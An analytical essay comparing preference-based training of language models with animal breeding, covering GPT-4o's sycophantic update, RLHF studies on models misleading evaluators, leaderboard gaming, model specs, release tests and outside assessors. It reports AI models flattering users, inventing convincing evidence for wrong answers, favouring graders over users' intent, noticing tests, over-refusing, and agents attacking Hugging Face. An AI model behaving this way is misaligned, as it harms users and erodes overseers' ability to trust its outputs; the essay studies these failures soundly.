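OpenAI trained the model on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The relative weights of these signals shaped the result, as the weights in a selection index do. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the model's use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal,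 which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it required before release measured it. The company released the update, giving the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns.

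The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

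The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes a New York Times investigation. The newspaper reported that a version called "HH" won the trials because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. But OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. If the newspaper is right, the company had a more specific warning than it admitted.

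The case is strong evidence that training on user approval contributed to the shift, but OpenAI has not reported an experiment that changes only the thumbs-up signal. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and likely amplified the shift.

This case is still closer to dog breeding than any of the laboratory studies are. Users liked the product, as buyers like Pugs, while people with more experience of what could go wrong were uneasy, as vets are. The biggest difference is that OpenAI could fix the problem in less than a week because it had a saved copy of the old model. But the behavior was also so obvious that people noticed it over a weekend, and a milder change might have lasted much longer.

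### Do raters approve more wrong answers?

Owners of flat-faced dogs often think noisy breathing is normal. Training could make an AI's mistakes harder to see, which would be more worrying. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) seemed to show this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs, then asked people to judge whether the answers were correct. Evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

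After training, people approved the models' answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the answers were hardly any more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose sharply:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
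| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being lazier. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the earlier model's typically failed the first one. On the story questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

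Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to build on this work and found serious problems in its code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code cut the stories off so early that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer, so the language model could rarely learn to be right. The reward model didn't see the story at all and could only judge whether an argument sounded good.

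Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Even then, they did not reproduce the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell, so the result also depended on other details of the setup.

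This undermines the story experiments as evidence about normal training. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the answers that were still wrong would fool people more easily. They didn't rerun the programming experiment either, though they found that its code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the original study shows how strong the effect is in practice.

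Preference training has therefore not been shown to make people approve more wrong answers under realistic conditions. The original study does show that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate if its evaluator lacks the information to tell the difference. A show judge who never sees a dog sleep is in a similar position. But the study's evaluators misjudged programs that had changed in ways that got past their checks, which has no close parallel in breeding. A Pug's owner, for example, misjudges the dog because snoring is familiar.

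### Do answers become alike?

In the ideal form of training, strong selection should reduce the variety of a model's answers. In the earlier example of a model with four equally likely answers, the chance that it gives the same answer twice in a row is 25% before training, 37% at a selection strength of 1 and 62% at a strength of 2. This happens only because the answers have different rewards, and training would not change their probabilities if the rewards were equal.

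Experiments have found that real preference training can make a model's answers less varied. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained only on example answers with models that had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The second group coped better with unfamiliar prompts but gave much less varied answers. Because the study compared successive stages of training, it is fairly direct evidence that the reinforcement learning caused the loss of variety.

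Different companies' models also resemble one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave many models requests with no single right answer. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different developers often produced very similar answers. Preference training may be part of the reason, but the companies also train their models on much of the same text, and some models learn from the output of others. A study of finished models can't separate these causes.

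Other kinds of training can reduce variety too. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* reports such a loss when a model serves as its own teacher. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original story experiment, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. But the model had already answered B in 88.5% of cases before preference training, so the reward did not cause all of this uniformity.

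Popular sires and shared selection indexes reduced variety in dogs and Holsteins because many breeders preferred the same few animals. Language models lose variety in a similar way, but the consequences are different. Inbreeding makes animals ill, and a closed breed can permanently lose a working gene. A language model has no equivalent of recessive disease, and its developers can go back to the more varied starting model.

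### Competing for the top of a leaderboard

AI companies also compete for the approval of the same judges. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors enter a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site ranks the language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. A high ranking brings a company publicity, much as a best-in-show title does for a kennel.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that some companies tested many versions privately and published only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. To see how much luck matters, they secretly submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

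Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference between the copies could easily be due to chance. A company can exploit this by entering many times and reporting only its best score. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high. A breeder who enters one dog under many judges and advertises only the best result benefits in the same way.

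The site's operators dispute how much this matters. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes come in. It also objects to a simulation in which private testing appeared to add far more, because the result depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. That objection is fair. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also gives two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. Both sides have a stake, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it.

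High scores that come from luck fade, but a company can also raise its score by changing its model to suit the voters. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with different shares of data from the site. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena replies that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

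This experiment shows that training on a contest's own material can raise scores on a similar test much more than it improves the model elsewhere. But it used ordinary fine-tuning on examples, so it doesn't show whether preference-based training has the same effect. AI companies compete with each other, as show breeders do. Cattle breeders kept producing taller animals for almost twenty years because judges rewarded height, and stopped only after meatpackers complained. AI companies' customers can complain too, and a business that pays for working software has little reason to care which answer visitors to a website preferred.

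## Which breeding reforms could help preference-based training?

A company whose model writes broken software loses programmers as customers, so it has a commercial reason to fix the model. A model that flatters people may gain customers, and its bad advice may harm people who never used it. Breeders had similarly mixed incentives. Dairy breeders added fertility to their selection index because a cow that fails to conceive costs money, but most of the biggest chicken companies accepted leg problems, which cost them little.

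Each of the main breeding reforms has a counterpart in AI training. Each also relies on a new measure that could become another proxy, and some address only harms someone already has a reason to fix.

### Rewriting the standard

The closest thing in AI to a breed standard is a model specification, a developer's written description of how its models should behave. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published one.

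OpenAI revised its version, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company reorganized it around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped most of the detailed rules on style, so that style can adapt to people's preferences, but kept a stronger default of approaching questions objectively. A user can ask the model to argue one side, but the model shouldn't take a side merely because the user seems to want to hear it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI also criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval".

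The softer wording of the British Bulldog standard had no clear effect on the dogs, probably because judges and breeders didn't have to act on it. OpenAI is in a better position because it both writes the standard, called the Model Spec, and trains the models. It also measures how well they follow it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) gave OpenAI's models 596 prompts covering every part of the Spec that deals with text. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

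Part of the rise came from changes to the Spec after OpenAI had trained the older models. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers and also got the highest score, so it may have favored answers like its own. Researchers checked the grading guides against human judgments, which should limit this problem. The tests date from March, so they can't show whether the October revision changed anything. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version.

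Vague wording causes problems in model specs as it does in breed standards. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests in which two worthwhile values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Three AI models judged whether OpenAI's models had followed the Spec on samples of these requests. Any two of the judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and much of their disagreement came from reading the principles differently. *Mind the Gap* (2026) makes the related point that when principles conflict, the outcome depends on the discretion of raters and on the training method, much as the meaning of "moderately short" depends on the show judge.

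Chan warns that reporting compliance could make specifications worse. A developer under pressure to show a high score might write vaguer rules or leave out behavior that is hard to train, and the score would then be one more proxy. Mowshowitz sees a related weakness in the new Spec. Many of its added examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in a hard case.

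The comparison with dogs is limited because a model, unlike a dog, can learn from the written standard it is meant to meet. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

### Rewarding results

The exercise test for flat-faced dogs improved on the show ring because it measured breathing instead of looks. Similarly, when a computer can check the result, developers can reward a model for reaching the correct answer to a math problem or writing a program that passes its tests, whether or not a rater would have liked the response.

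OpenAI gives a small example of the benefit. An earlier version of its Model Spec advised models to show their work before answering a hard calculation. The company says its models now learn to do this through reinforcement learning, without the rule. But it adds that much of what people ask has no such objective standard. For example, there is no single correct answer to how bluntly to criticize a friend's novel.

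A checkable reward can also fail if the check is weak. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, rewarding a model for passing two simple tests made its faulty programs harder for people to catch. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a more general problem from the safety group's earlier work with OpenAI. As reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favor what the grader preferred over what users had asked for or what OpenAI's leaders had said they wanted. A dog can't work out what the vet is scoring, so breeding gives little guidance on this problem.

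When a computer can't check an answer, developers could ask users to rate it after seeing its consequences. Pig breeders made a similar change when they began counting living piglets on day five instead of at birth.

Suppose a model can respond to business plans with either praise or criticism. Of 100 people who receive praise, 80 approve at once. A year later, 60 of the 100 plans have failed, and only the other 40 people still approve. Of 100 people who receive criticism, 60 approve at once and 70 approve a year later. Praise leads by 20 percentage points in the immediate ratings, but criticism leads by 30 in the later ones.

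The later ratings are harder to collect. If half of the satisfied people reply to the follow-up but only a tenth of the others do, praise gets 20 approvals out of 26 (77%) and criticism gets 35 out of 38 (92%). Criticism still has the higher approval rate, but its lead has shrunk by half. This bias probably affects voluntary breathing tests for dogs too. AI developers could reduce it by following up a random sample of users and working hard to get replies.

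Another obstacle is that the later ratings may arrive after the company has replaced the model. The company could train a reward model to predict those ratings from the answers, as cattle breeders predict a calf's future fertility from its DNA. The prediction would also be a proxy, so the company would have to keep comparing it with what happened to users.

Even a perfect follow-up would miss people outside the conversation. In one example from OpenAI's new Spec, a user might regret sending an angry email, and the model can point this out beforehand. If it doesn't, the user can rate it poorly later, but the person who received the email can't.

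### Setting the weights

Developers can combine separate rewards for accuracy, helpfulness and style, as livestock breeders combine traits in an index. OpenAI was already using several rewards when the GPT-4o update made the model more sycophantic, so developers also need to weight the rewards correctly. Mistakes in the weights matter more as selection gets stronger.

Suppose a model is equally likely to agree with a user's mistake or to correct it. Agreeing scores 2 for approval and 0 for accuracy, while correcting scores 1 for each. If approval has a weight of 1, the ideal training formula gives these results:

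| Weight on accuracy | Answers that agree with the mistake, selection strength 1 | Answers that agree with the mistake, selection strength 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 0.7% |

Even when accuracy has a weight of 0.5 in the reward, strong selection makes almost every answer wrong. Similarly, fertility can keep falling in a dairy herd even when the breeding index includes it. Near the balance point, a modest error in the weight is enough to turn a model that nearly always corrects people into one that nearly always agrees with them.

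Dairy breeders can at least look up the price of milk, but an AI developer has no market price for the harm done when a user makes a bad decision about a marriage or a medicine. The developer may well find it easier to put a value on customers who return. OpenAI says it intends to optimize answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. That is a promise to give weight to the right things, but outsiders would need to see the training to know whether the company keeps it.

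Another approach is to rule out certain trade-offs. In England, a farmer can't use higher productivity to justify keeping a breed whose genes can be expected to harm it. OpenAI's Model Spec sets similar priorities. Neither users nor developers can override its hard rules, and only an explicit instruction can change defaults such as truthfulness, while style can change in response to a user's hints. But OpenAI says the Spec describes the behavior it wants, not how it produces that behavior, so these priorities may still be weighed against other goals during training.

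Firm limits also have a drawback, because a model with strict rules may refuse harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues found unnecessary refusals in every leading model they studied.

### Refusing to release a popular model

The vets at Crufts can turn away a dog that the judge has just put first. The AI counterpart is a test that can block a model even if users like it. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. Afterward, it promised to let behavior problems block a release even when user trials looked good. In March 2026, it listed sycophancy among the things it assesses separately.

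In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. This is the clearest sign that a test can override commercial plans. Withholding a model is a stronger penalty than any at Crufts, where the owner of a disqualified dog can still breed from it. It also costs the company money, which suggests that OpenAI took the results seriously. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, and nobody outside the company could have forced it to withhold the model.

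Retesting can weaken the check by giving bad models more chances to pass. Suppose a test wrongly passes one bad model in ten, and a company submits five retrained versions that are all still bad. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Training on the test would weaken the check further, because the model could learn to do well on those questions without changing elsewhere. Some tests therefore need to stay out of the training process altogether.

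A release test can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checks on a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so a model could do damage before its release test, unlike a show dog waiting for its vet check. A model may also notice that it is being tested.

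### Examiners from outside

Almost all the Swedish show judges were also breeders, and vets earn money from treating sick dogs. AI companies have a simpler conflict of interest when they grade their own models. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

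The company can still remove evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where redactions affected them, so readers know where evidence is missing but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

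METR has shown that it will disagree with a company it reviews. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A kennel club seems unlikely to publish a similar concern about its own champions.

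Critics doubt that this amounts to independence. In September, before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and close social ties to the company, which METR had partly disclosed. He also pointed out that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. METR's review of the risk report, published in November, is some evidence against the worry about social ties, but not against the point about authority. Unlike a vet at Crufts, who can stop a dog from competing, METR can only publish its findings and rely on others to act.

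OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable. Transluce's staff have six weeks, OpenAI must approve each staff member, and they can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment for the work, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

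Assessors also have difficulty talking to employees. Apollo Research's terms require its assessors to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who contacts them and isn't on an approved list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

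These examiners were also chosen to examine particular dangers, and an independent examiner helps only with the problems it is asked to study. Their published plans cover models that deceive people, resist control or speed up AI research, and Transluce will also look at tests for manipulation. Ordinary flattery and poor personal advice get much less attention, although they are the harms most like the Pug's snoring, which owners live with and seldom report.

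### Can variety prevent a narrow model?

Crossing Pugs with Jack Russells worked because the Jack Russells had genes that the Pugs lacked. The nearest equivalent in training is to recruit raters who know or value things that the existing raters don't. Adding more raters with the same blind spot would be like crossing two flat-faced breeds. For example, if none of the existing raters can recognize a wrong dose of a medicine, adding a few pharmacists would help more than adding a thousand people who can't recognize it either.

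But recruiting varied raters doesn't guarantee varied answers. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a direct answer and 40% prefer a gentle one, and the developer fits one reward model to all of their choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the direct answer's odds start at 1.5 to 1. At a selection strength of 10, they become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives the gentle answer less than 2% of the time.

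Letting the model adapt to each user would preserve both kinds of answer, and OpenAI now intends its models to adapt their style in this way. Adapting facts to each user would be dangerous because it is sycophancy, which is a good reason to keep objectivity as a separate default.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model slows the loss of answers the model already gives, much as limiting the use of popular sires slows the loss of gene variants. Unlike an outcross, it adds nothing new. It also slows useful changes, such as the removal of any flattery the starting model has picked up from human writing.

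Models from different companies still vary somewhat. Zhang and colleagues found that, where the rules were ambiguous, Anthropic's Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's and xAI's models efficiency. People who dislike one model's priorities can therefore choose another, but a false belief shared by all the companies' raters would still end up in every model.

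### Is better data enough?

An optimist could argue, with some evidence, that most of these measures are unnecessary and that developers mainly need better preference data. Reward models already score corrections above agreement on most factual questions, which suggests that the remaining errors are fixable. Accuracy also rose in Chandna and colleagues' rerun of the story experiment once training used complete stories. Raters with more time, more expertise and access to the facts should produce better rewards.

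Better data requires better-informed judgments, however, not just more of them. Surveying a thousand more owners who think snoring is normal would only make breeders more certain that buyers accept it. Good data is also expensive, and an AI company has little commercial reason to pay experts to correct answers that its users already like. This approach therefore seems most promising for faults that a competent rater can recognize and customers would pay to avoid.

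A pessimist could reply that improvements to human judgment won't last, because models will eventually produce work that people can't evaluate. Raters would then reward whatever looks right to them, and the people who write rubrics, set weights and design release tests would have the same difficulty. There are early signs of this problem. METR's team had extensive access to Anthropic's data on AI research, yet much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about it.

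The pessimist's argument is weaker where checking a result is easier than producing it. A person who couldn't have found a proof can let a computer verify it, and a farmer doesn't need to understand genetics to see that a cow is lame. But checking works only if the result is visible in time and the model doesn't arrange what the examiner sees. Breeders have always known more than their animals about what a test was for, so their reforms have never had to work without that advantage.
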